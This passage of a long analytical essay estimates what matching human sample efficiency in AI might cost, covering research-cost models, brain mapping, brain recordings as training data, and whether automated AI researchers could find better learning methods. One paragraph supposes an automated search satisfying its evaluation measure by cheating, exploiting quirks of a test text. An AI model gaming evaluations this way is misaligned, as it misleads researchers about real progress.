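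18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15

So each doubling took about 15% more research than the previous one. With that value of g, the model gives a cost of about $1 trillion for closing the million-fold gap, a hundredth of Lambert's figure.

The figure from chips is a better guide than the one for the American economy as a whole, because work on sample efficiency has one measurable goal, as chip design does. Making a whole economy twice as productive means improving everything from haircuts to steel mills. Bloom and colleagues found a much steeper decline for the whole economy, where research productivity halved about every 13 years. At a growth rate of 1.5% a year, the economy takes 46 years to double its productivity. Each doubling would then need about 12 times as much research as the last, and ten doublings would cost more than the world could pay.

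AI's own record of efficiency gains is for computing rather than data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Epoch AI found that the cost of training the leading models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. If research spending grew equally fast, each halving cost about 1.8 times as much as the one before (2.4^(8/12) ≈ 1.8). At that rate, 10 doublings would cost $4.5 trillion and 20 would cost $1,600 trillion.

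This probably overstates g by a wide margin. AI companies spent more because larger models were more useful and attracted more customers, and they would have done so even if good ideas had stayed as easy to find. When spending on a field rises for other reasons, its research appears to become less productive. Some of the measured improvement also came from better training text, which Patel and Han found had saved more computing than better model designs.

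If g is between 1.15 and 1.5, a range based on judgement rather than measurement, the model gives a cost of $0.2 trillion to $1.1 trillion for closing the 1,000-fold gap and $1 trillion to $66 trillion for the million-fold gap. Lambert's figure is above both ranges, but it corresponds to a g of 1.54, which is so close to 1.5 that the model doesn't rule his figure out.

### One cheap idea

The model assumes that progress comes in steps of equal size, but progress in language models seems to have been uneven. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in computing efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 in total, and they estimated from other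 studies that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

Most of the improvement that could be explained came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Small refinements together contributed less. The transformer's advantage grows as models get larger, so it hardly showed in small tests.

The transformer cost little to develop. Eight people, most of them at Google, published it in 2017. They trained their larger model on eight chips for three and a half days, and renting those 672 chip-hours would have cost about $1,000 at the time. Even if their salaries and failed experiments cost $10 million, that would be a ten-millionth of Lambert's figure.

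It would be a mistake to take this as the normal price of a breakthrough. Thousands of other researchers were trying to improve language models in those years, and most of their ideas came to little. The transformer also relied on a technique called attention, which others had developed for translation software several years earlier. To estimate what the next such idea will cost, we have to include the failures:

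expected cost = cost of testing one idea ÷ chance that it works

If a proper test costs $5 million and one idea in 1,000 works, the expected cost of finding one that works is $5 billion. That cost would reach $100 trillion only if one idea in 20 million worked. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. Very few papers contain a new idea about sample efficiency, but even if every one did, it would take nearly a thousand years of submissions at that rate to produce 20 million ideas.

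The cost also depends on luck. Even if we knew that one idea in 1,000 works, we would have a 5% chance of having to test more than 3,000 to find one that works. We don't know the odds, and the long search for a brain-like learning rule that beats backpropagation suggests that they may be very low. But researchers tested most of those rules on tiny networks, where the transformer's main advantage wouldn't have appeared either.

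The research would cost the most if human efficiency comes from many inborn drives that work only in the right combination. At $2 per chip-hour, simulating one human lifetime of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Testing 30 drives one at a time would take 31 runs and cost $43 million, while testing every combination would cost about $1,500 trillion. This range is wider than any in the table.

### What investors are paying for

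Very little money goes directly to sample efficiency. The best-funded company with that aim is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory that raised $1 billion in October. Stanciuc reports that it had already raised $180 million in January and that the October investors valued it at $6 billion, although it has nothing to sell yet. Only the $1.18 billion it has raised, not the valuation, is available for research.

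Some of that money has gone into getting more work out of each chip. The founders are writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, and one of them, Asher Spector, said that a 10% gain in performance would be "tremendously economically valuable". The company expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data. Its investors could therefore profit even if no machine comes close to human sample efficiency, so their willingness to invest is weak evidence that matching it would be cheap.

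Flourish, a startup that is studying the brain directly, has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, and about a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. It plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes that can cost millions of dollars each. One of its main subjects will be cortical columns, groups of neurons that many scientists think play a key role in processing information.

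Flourish's stated goal, however, is to save energy. The company estimates that a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it wants to cut the card's consumption more than tenfold. That wouldn't by itself reduce the data a model needs. Flourish also plans a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it, which is more relevant to sample efficiency. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

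Two other laboratories are trying different methods. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which builds world models, raised about $1 billion in March. David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn from their own experience by trial and reward. Early in 2026, news outlets reported that he was seeking about $1 billion. His approach would reduce the need for human text, but programs that learn this way have often needed enormous amounts of practice, so even if it succeeds, it won't necessarily make machines more sample efficient.

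If Silver raised his $1 billion, the four companies have about $3.7 billion between them, or about 1/27,000 of $100 trillion. That is also small compared with other spending on AI. Xinhua reports that venture capital funds invested $510 billion in 2025, 53% of it in AI, or about $270 billion. The leading AI companies may spend more on sample efficiency than all four start-ups do, but they don't publish those figures.

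### Mapping the brain

Researchers could use a connectome, a map of every connection in a brain, to rule out theories about how the brain learns. Marblestone thinks this would be much faster than answering each question with a separate experiment. One open question is whether the front of the brain connects to the areas for hearing in the same way as to those for sight.

The cost of mapping a brain depends heavily on the technology. Marblestone told Patel that a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the first map of a whole mouse brain would cost several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a non-profit that Marblestone's company supports, is trying to reduce this to $10 million to $30 million. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's. If costs rise in proportion, a human map would cost several trillion dollars at the Wellcome estimate, but $10 billion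 to $30 billion at E11's target price.

The standard way to map brain tissue is to cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. This shows the outlines of the cells but few of the molecules inside them. E11 uses light instead, which doesn't damage the tissue, so researchers can wash the same sample and stain it repeatedly for different molecules. The resulting map would show each cell's type and which molecules sit at its synapses. It wouldn't directly show the strength of each connection, so researchers would have to estimate that by comparing the map with recordings of brain activity.

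Marblestone doesn't think anyone needs a map of every neuron in a human brain, and he thinks a well-funded effort could deliver useful maps within about ten years. He says the work will have little practical value if AI transforms the world within the next few years. When he asked AI companies for money seven or eight years ago, few were interested. Philanthropists have paid for E11's work so far, but the US National Science Foundation has started a programme that might support such projects.

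Governments have spent moderate sums on similar research. The European Union's Human Brain Project cost about €607 million over the ten years to 2023. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health committed $150 million over five years to develop ways of mapping whole mammal brains. The former manager of MICrONS, another American programme, argues in The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* that this patchwork of funding isn't enough. He points out that the complete map of a fruit fly's brain relied on three separate funders whose support happened to coincide.

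He proposes a private institute to study intelligence, with at least $1 billion in initial funding and about $100 million for each major project. Projects might include recording every cell in a brain during complex behaviour, or imitating a whole brain's mental functions in software. He expects the institute to support itself within a decade by selling its technology and investing in its own start-ups. Twelve companies that came out of MICrONS have raised $170 million, which shows that investors find the tools valuable but is not evidence that the maps have improved AI. He also predicts that the institute could map the circuits for decision-making in several species within five years and then use what it learned to improve language models, but this has not been demonstrated.

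Together, these proposals would cost a few billion dollars. If a map revealed even roughly which inborn drives matter, it could save much more than that on training runs. But there is a real chance that it would reveal nothing engineers can use. The wiring of *C. elegans* has been public since 1986, and scientists still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour.

### How much a brain recording is worth

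Engineers could also use brain activity as training data, without understanding how the brain works. Suppose a model learns to recognise dogs from labelled photographs. An engineer could also train it to predict the brain activity of a person looking at each photograph. The label is only one word, while the recording might reveal which features of the photograph the person's brain responded to. Marblestone points out that AI companies would already be doing this if every phone contained a brain scanner.

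Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, worked out when such recordings would be worth buying. They studied a simplified mathematical model in which brain activity and correct answers both depend on the input in a linear way. The learner first finds the features of the input that predict brain activity. It then learns the task, with a penalty for relying on any other features. Lewis and colleagues define an exchange rate ρ (rho) between the two kinds of data:

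error with B recordings and T labelled examples = error with T + ρB labelled examples alone

If ρ is 3, each recording is worth three labelled examples. The rate can be above or below 1. It is highest when the task is hard to learn from labels but brain activity is easy to predict, and it falls as the number of recordings grows. When there are plenty of both kinds of data, the total value of all the recordings levels off at:

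σ² × (d − k)² ÷ (d × m²)

Here d is the number of input features, k is the number of those features that the recorded brain activity depends on, σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, and m measures how much of the task depends on features that the recordings miss. Because m is squared, doubling it cuts the maximum value to a quarter.

In their example, Lewis and colleagues use pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so d is 4,096. They assume that the scanner picks up 410 relevant features and that m is 0.05, where 1 means the recordings missed everything relevant. With their noise settings, σ² is about 15, and the formula gives a maximum of about 20 million labelled examples. If a person labels one picture every two seconds for $15 an hour, 20 million labels cost about $170,000. No quantity of brain recordings would be worth more than $170,000 for this task, even though Lewis and colleagues chose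 settings that favour brain data.

In one example from Lewis and colleagues, a company with a fixed budget should buy no brain recordings once each costs 20 times as much as a label. If an hour in a brain scanner costs $500 and produces as many samples as an hour of labelling at $15, each recording already costs about 33 times as much as a label. Lewis and colleagues conclude that recordings are worth collecting only in narrow circumstances and in small quantities. They could make sense for tasks where each labelled example is very expensive, such as an expert's judgement of a rare disease.

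According to the analysis, recordings help in the long run by teaching the model what to ignore. The model can learn from labels to use the features that the brain responds to. Someone who recognises a dog pays little attention to the pattern of the grass behind it, and a model that ignored the grass from the start wouldn't need thousands of pictures to learn to do so. People get much the same advantage from their priors.

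Real brains and real tasks aren't linear, so the numbers may be far off. Experiments with real recordings have reported modest improvements, but some of these may not have come from the brain data, because training a model to predict structured noise can also help it slightly. The theory doesn't cover the possibility that a recording or a map could lead someone to a new learning method, which might then save data on every task. Still, the theory gives little support to the idea that companies could reach human sample efficiency by paying to scan enough people. The fraction of labelled examples that recordings save falls to zero as the number of examples grows, and leading models train on trillions of tokens.

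### Fusion and the genome

Fusion research shows how badly people can underestimate the cost of copying something nature does. In 2006, the governments behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, expected to build it for about €5 billion. ITER's own estimates have since passed €20 billion, and the United States Department of Energy suggested a total of $65 billion in 2018, which ITER disputes. The reactor will never supply electricity, and it won't run on its full fuel mixture until 2039 at the earliest.

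DNA sequencing followed the opposite pattern. The first human genome cost about $3 billion, or roughly a dollar for each letter of DNA. According to Marblestone, the price then fell about a million-fold in ten years. He credits the US government's genome institute, which got companies to compete on price, and a new method that read millions of DNA fragments at once. In the cost model, a million-fold improvement is 20 doublings. The cost of each doubling cannot have risen much from one to the next, or nobody could have paid for all 20 in a decade.

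Genome project researchers knew what a finished genome was and how to read one slowly, so the remaining work was to make a known process cheaper. Fusion researchers also know the physics they need, but every full-size test takes a huge machine and many years. Ideas for improving sample efficiency are cheaper to test, since a small team can try one on rented chips in weeks. But nobody working on the problem has even a slow, expensive method of matching the brain that they could improve.

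Lambert's figure of $100 trillion is 1,500 times the highest estimate for ITER and 33,000 times the cost of the Human Genome Project. Matching human learning could cost that much if researchers had to repeat a large part of evolution's search, or if they had to close a million-fold gap in sample efficiency and each doubling cost 50% more than the last. If they need only one good idea, or if costs rise as slowly as they did in chip design, the total is more likely to be between a few billion dollars and about $1 trillion. Most of the money would pay for experiments, so the cost could also fall a great deal if AI systems took over the research.

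## Could AI systems do the research themselves?

Patel noted in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work on sample efficiency. According to *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

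In November, Patel wrote that AI systems as good as the best human researchers were only a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months.

### Can an inefficient learner invent an efficient one?

A reader who commented on the June essay at Dwarkesh Podcast called the plan circular because it assumes that systems without human-like learning will work out how human-like learning is done. If original research requires such learning, the companies would need systems that already have it before they could start.

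Another reader replied that an inefficient system could still stumble on an efficient method, and that this would be "just an expensive search". A system can produce something with an ability that it lacks itself. People who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads built calculators that can multiply them, and natural selection, which can't learn to read or drive, produced brains that can learn to do both.

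The first reader answered that evolution produced efficient learning through a different kind of system, rather than by scaling up an inefficient one. That is a good argument against trying to make today's models learn like people just by enlarging them. But an automated researcher would write and test programs for a new learner, and that learner need not resemble the model that wrote its code.

Using AI systems to research sample efficiency isn't circular, but it could still take a very large amount of compute. Cotra estimates that evolution's search took about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and AI systems would have to search far more efficiently. Their own poor sample efficiency could hold them back. Within one project, a researcher mainly has to absorb the last result and choose the next experiment. Models can do this in context, where they learn almost as well as people. Lasting expertise is harder for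 them to build. Someone who has spent five years on failed experiments has a feel for what won't work, but a model with fixed parameters can rely only on its notes.

### From virtual tasks to real ones

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), the research organisation Forethought discusses a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips grows slowly. The explosion begins roughly when a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. At that point, the AIs would be faster and far more numerous than the people but would still need more data to learn anything new. Forethought expects them to develop a highly sample-efficient learning method anyway.

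Forethought argues that a learning algorithm discovered on virtual tasks in a data centre could also work on a real road, even if a network trained on those tasks would fail there. The AlphaZero algorithm, for example, can learn either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Engineers developed the transformer for language, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human way of learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

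These examples are all successes, and people easily forget methods that worked on only one kind of task. EfficientZero V2 learns the same way in every Atari game, yet it beats people in some and fails badly in others. A method can also transfer to a new kind of task but lose its sample efficiency. The transformer works for images, but engineers had to train it on enormous collections of pictures.

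Forethought answers that researchers could test for transfer directly. They could develop a method on programming and mathematics, try it on video games and accounting software, and keep only what works across all of them and on a few real tasks. Evolution produced a general learner without such a test. This procedure makes transfer likely for work done on a computer, but it gives less assurance about driving or robotics, where each real trial takes time and can cause damage.

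### New methods have no textbooks

Forethought's most interesting argument is a more precise version of the circularity objection. Models can use the transformer well because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. When an AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist yet, and a model that needs thousands of examples won't learn much from a handful of papers about the new method. AI systems might therefore match human researchers at using existing techniques, then fall behind again when using techniques they invented themselves. Forethought calls this a paradigm tax.

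Companies can help models work with new techniques by having models write many varied examples of each one, or by improving how models learn from their prompts. The first approach is expensive, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. The second looks more promising because GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and kept useful notes on them, although a new kind of neural network is far more complicated than a puzzle game.

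AI systems' need for large amounts of data might not hinder them much in finding a sample-efficient learning method. People have been publishing ideas about brain-like learning since 1949, so a model searching among variations of those ideas would have plenty to read. The need for data would be the greatest hindrance if the method were unlike anything in the literature. Finding a sample-efficient method would also make later research much less dependent on large amounts of data, because a model could then learn a new idea from a few papers.

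Progress also slows as training data gets harder to improve. Companies have improved their data by filtering web pages and paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to copy. Once AI is better than the experts, it can no longer improve by copying them. Forethought thinks AI can still make progress by thinking longer to produce better demonstrations, and by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but each improvement will take more work.

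Forethought's forecast extrapolates from past gains in efficiency, but Forethought accepts that much of the gain may have come from better data. Epoch AI says the same in *the least understood driver of ai progress*, and Patel and Han's experiments also suggest this. A company looking for a better learning rule doesn't need better data for its experiments, since it can train every candidate on the same text, but the forecast may be less reliable. Patel doesn't think the role of data is an obstacle to automation, because machine-learning researchers made the improvements by finding better ways to filter text and generate more of it, which AI could do too. But finding a better way to filter text is different from finding a new way of learning. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, so there is no established trend for automated researchers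 to speed up.

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose that the first step takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the step before. All the steps together take:

12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If the tax makes every step 50% longer, the total time is 60 months, but each step is still shorter than the last. Forethought thinks the delays are unlikely to more than double the total time.

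The result depends on the tax staying constant. If it grew by 50% with every step, each step would take 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, and progress would slow. Some growth seems likely at first, because most of what people have written about AI would still apply after one new invention, but little of it might apply after ten. The tax should level off once none of the human writing is relevant, so its growth could delay the acceleration but probably not prevent it.

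### Running out of experiments

Forethought thinks a shortage of computing power threatens the process more than a shortage of data. If the supply of chips hardly grows, researchers benefit less from improvements that work best at large scale, such as the transformer, and Forethought suggests software might improve only half as fast.

Whether progress accelerates depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is above 1, they achieve each doubling faster than the last, and if it is below 1, they slow down. In the cost model, where each doubling costs g times as much as the one before, r works out as:

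r = ln 2 ÷ ln g

If g is 1.5, r is 1.7, and halving r gives 0.85, which is too low for acceleration. If g is 1.15, as in chip design, r is about 5 and stays well above 1 even when halved. These figures assume that software in general gets harder to improve at the same rate as sample efficiency, which nobody has shown. Still, they explain why Forethought says the caveat "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion.

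Karthik Tadepalli, in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes greater capability, which lets AI take over more research tasks, from greater efficiency, which lets it do more of the tasks it already handles on the same chips. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. He estimates that capability probably is, and that efficiency is very close to the required pace. The acceleration happened in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains explained 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than everything else in the model combined.

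But automated researchers could solve sample efficiency without any explosion. They only have to find one method, and it may be cheaper to test than most improvements to leading models. If simulating a human lifetime costs about $1.4 million, as Carlsmith's central estimate implies, they could run hundreds of full-size tests for the price of one training run like Grok 4's. Tests would be this cheap only for a method that learns from about as much data as a child gets. A method that cut Llama's 15 trillion tokens to 1 trillion would still need large, expensive tests.

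### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The increase is remarkable, but doing 26% of the work doesn't mean Claude has brought researchers 26% of the way to a breakthrough. If Claude did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts, extended the trend and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. His forecast assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate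 as the earlier ones, although companies would naturally hand over the easiest tasks first.

An outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main measurement was a combined benchmark score that had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

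The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a shortage of computing power for experiments has begun to matter.

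METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, and a company can improve that performance with more data and compute. METR's finding is good evidence that AI speeds up the kind of research Anthropic already does. But Anthropic could make twice as much progress on well-specified tasks every year without its models becoming any less dependent on data.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". He also expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to good execution. If he is right, automation will make new learning rules cheaper to test, but people may still have to come up with them.

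Others expect AI to do all of the research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe AI research would soon be automated from end to end. In a discussion reported in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla law, put the chance at about 20%.

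### From checking proofs to finding a learning method

Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. This autumn an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A system that learns so inefficiently can clearly make original discoveries, at least where the question is already clear, though some people had assumed it couldn't.

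The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and will use one that nobody can explain. Patel describes much of AI research as persistence and connecting known ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

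Finding a sample-efficient method looks like a well-posed problem. A company can fix the training text at 100 million words, let AI propose learning methods, and measure each method's loss on unseen text. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but Patel suggests other measures. One is how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and another is whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

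The AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that a system can't satisfy by cheating. That problem is worse here than in mathematics, where a proof checker accepts only a valid proof of the exact statement it receives. A learning method could score well on one collection of text by exploiting quirks of that text. Researchers can limit this by keeping several tests hidden, including games and subjects that the search never used.

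Checking a new learning method is also slower and less conclusive than checking a proof. A computer can verify each step of a proof, and a valid proof stays valid. Testing a learning method requires training a network, and the result applies only to that size of network and that data. The pretraining on cellular automata looked useful until another team chose better starting weights. An AI that runs thousands of small experiments will find many such false improvements, and the larger tests needed to expose them cost money.

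The successes in mathematics therefore carry over well if the missing method is a short recipe whose benefits show up in small networks. If the method works only in full-size networks, or depends on drives that help only after a simulated childhood, an AI system would get too few chances to learn from its mistakes for those successes to carry over well.

Marblestone doubts that companies can train every skill that research requires. Writing code for an experiment is easy to practise because running the code shows whether it works. Choosing a question worth years of work is much harder to practise, since the reward comes years later and nobody can repeat the choice a thousand times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly distinguishes between carrying out a specified task, designing an approach to a goal and deciding which problems are worth working on. Claude wrote more than 80% of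 the company's new code by May, but that mostly shows skill at carrying out tasks and designing approaches.

There is some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Researchers make many such choices every week, so small improvements add up. But choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing the project, and the comparison may flatter Claude because people may have chosen unusually badly at points they found difficult.

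### Cheaper researchers, expensive experiments

Automation would reduce the cost of labour first. To see how much that matters, suppose the research would otherwise cost $1 trillion, of which $300 billion pays people and $700 billion pays for computing. If AI does the same work as people for 1/a of their cost, needs 1/e as many experiments and pays p times today's price for computing, the total in billions of dollars is:

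p × (300/a + 700/e)

The price p applies to both terms because the AI researchers run on chips too.

| Labour | Experiments needed | Price of computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times cheaper | The same number | Unchanged | $703 billion |
| 100 times cheaper | A tenth as many | Unchanged | $73 billion |
| 100 times cheaper | The same number | 10 times higher | $7 trillion |
| 100 times cheaper | A tenth as many | 10 times higher | $730 billion |

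The split is invented, but any split where computing takes a large share gives the same pattern. Making labour almost free saves only 30% here, and most of the possible saving comes from choosing better experiments.

AI labour is still expensive. According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million per researcher. OpenAI presumably thinks the extra output is worth the money, but total spending rises if researchers use AI to do more work instead of the same work for less.

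Computing could also become more expensive. Import AI describes how demand from AI is bidding up the price of computers, and cites Patel's argument that computing might cost ten times as much in coming years. Automated research would add to that demand. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects companies to shift chips from serving customers to training as automated research gets closer, and total capital spending on AI to exceed $10 trillion, a tenth of Lambert's figure, by the end of the decade. When companies use some of those chips to look for a learning method, the cost is what the chips could have earned from customers.

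Automation could reduce the time the research takes much more than its cost. A thousand AI researchers working day and night might finish a decade of small experiments in months but still spend about as much on computing. If human efficiency depends on the right combination of drives, thinking faster wouldn't reduce the number of combinations to test. To lower the cost, the AI researchers would have to work out which combinations to skip.

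## Is human-like sample efficiency worth its price?

Research on sample efficiency competes with work on existing models for chips, money and skilled people. Lambert wants the leading laboratories to favour existing models, and his argument for building on strengths is about returns. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on better data and larger training runs and be fairly sure of getting $3 billion back. If it spends the same $1 billion on a new learning method with a 1% chance of working, success would have to bring in $300 billion to give the same average return.

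Nobody knows whether 1% is the right number or when such a method would arrive, and companies have to cover their expenses in the meantime. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and its core business plan is to have AI help build better AI. Researchers can also work on the wrong problems, as the field did according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, concentrating on ones that in retrospect weren't the important ones.

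Lambert also thinks that imitating people restricts engineers unnecessarily. In 2025 he predicted that systems built on language models would learn continually, but not in the way people do. He accepts that the field needs fundamental science, but he doesn't think it determines progress at the frontier.

His appeal to the bitter lesson is weaker, because a method of learning from little data would fit the lesson if it were general and kept improving with more computing power. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed believe an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator.

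Patel argues that efficient learning would be worth much more in a machine than in a person, because a machine can be copied. Suppose a person needs 1,000 practice examples to learn a speciality, a current model needs a million, and each example costs $50 to prepare. A company has to train the model only once, whereas every person has to learn separately.

| Who learns | Cost for 1 million workers | Cost for 10 workers |
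|---|---|---|
| People | $50 billion | $500,000 |
| A current model, copied | $50 million | $50 million |
| A model as sample-efficient as a person, copied | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In the large occupation, copying has already removed 99.9% of the cost, so better learning could save little more. This supports Lambert. In the small occupation, the current model costs 100 times as much to train as the people do, while the efficient model costs a tenth as much. If engineers could also merge what different copies learned, a thousand copies working for a thousand clients could gain a thousand years of experience in one year. People can't merge their experience this way, and a model that learns little from each client wouldn't gain much by doing so.

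### When training pays for itself

A company recovers the cost of teaching a model a skill after this many uses:

uses needed = cost of training ÷ saving per use

If training a skill costs $50 million and each use saves $5, the company needs 10 million uses to break even. A skill that customers use 100 million times saves $500 million, for a profit of $450 million. Making the training 1,000 times cheaper would raise that profit by only 11%. A skill that customers use 10,000 times saves $50,000, so the company loses almost all of its $50 million. If the training were 1,000 times cheaper, the company would break even.

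Patel accepts this reasoning for common work. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read all the public code on the code-sharing website GitHub before becoming a competent developer. That person would reach retirement age long before finishing, and even after that could work on only one project at a time, while a model can read all of the code and work on millions of projects.

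But the company may not have long to collect its savings. Patel cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He thinks they catch up so quickly because anyone with access to a model can train another model on its answers. If competition wiped out the profit on a new skill after four months, the company would need about 83,000 uses a day to recover $50 million. Customers would still benefit from the skill after that, but the company that paid for the training might not.

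### What companies pay for data

Much of the money goes to experts. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of foundation models. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If the experts earned $100 an hour on average, their share would pay for about 4 million hours of work in those six months, equivalent to about 4,000 people working full time.

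Companies also buy environments, which are simulated workplaces for training models. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a task might be to build a table of revenue by region, with software that checks the result. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people in this business early in 2026. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the messaging program Slack can cost $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000.

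The model then makes many attempts at each task, which uses about $2,400 of computing, according to an estimate that Barber and Denain cite. With $1,000 for the task, the total is $3,400, so $50 million would pay for nearly 15,000 tasks. A narrow skill may need far fewer. One researcher had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000. A $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks, and with $960,000 of computing, teaching the skill would cost $1.36 million. At $5 a use, it would pay for itself after 272,000 uses.

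In this example, halving the number of attempts would save more money than getting the tasks for free. Much of the cost of inefficient learning is therefore spending on computing, so counting only payments to experts understates it.

In any case, those payments are small compared with spending on computing. OpenAI expected to spend about $500 million on training data this year, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Barber and Denain give a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing, 38 times as much. The $500 million looks low compared with Mercor's sales and may leave out environments. Anthropic, a smaller company at the time, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments alone over a year.

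Estimates of the suppliers' revenue vary too. *Feeding the machine* gives a reported revenue of $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, and more than $1 billion for its competitor Surge. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts Scale's revenue that year above $1.4 billion. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

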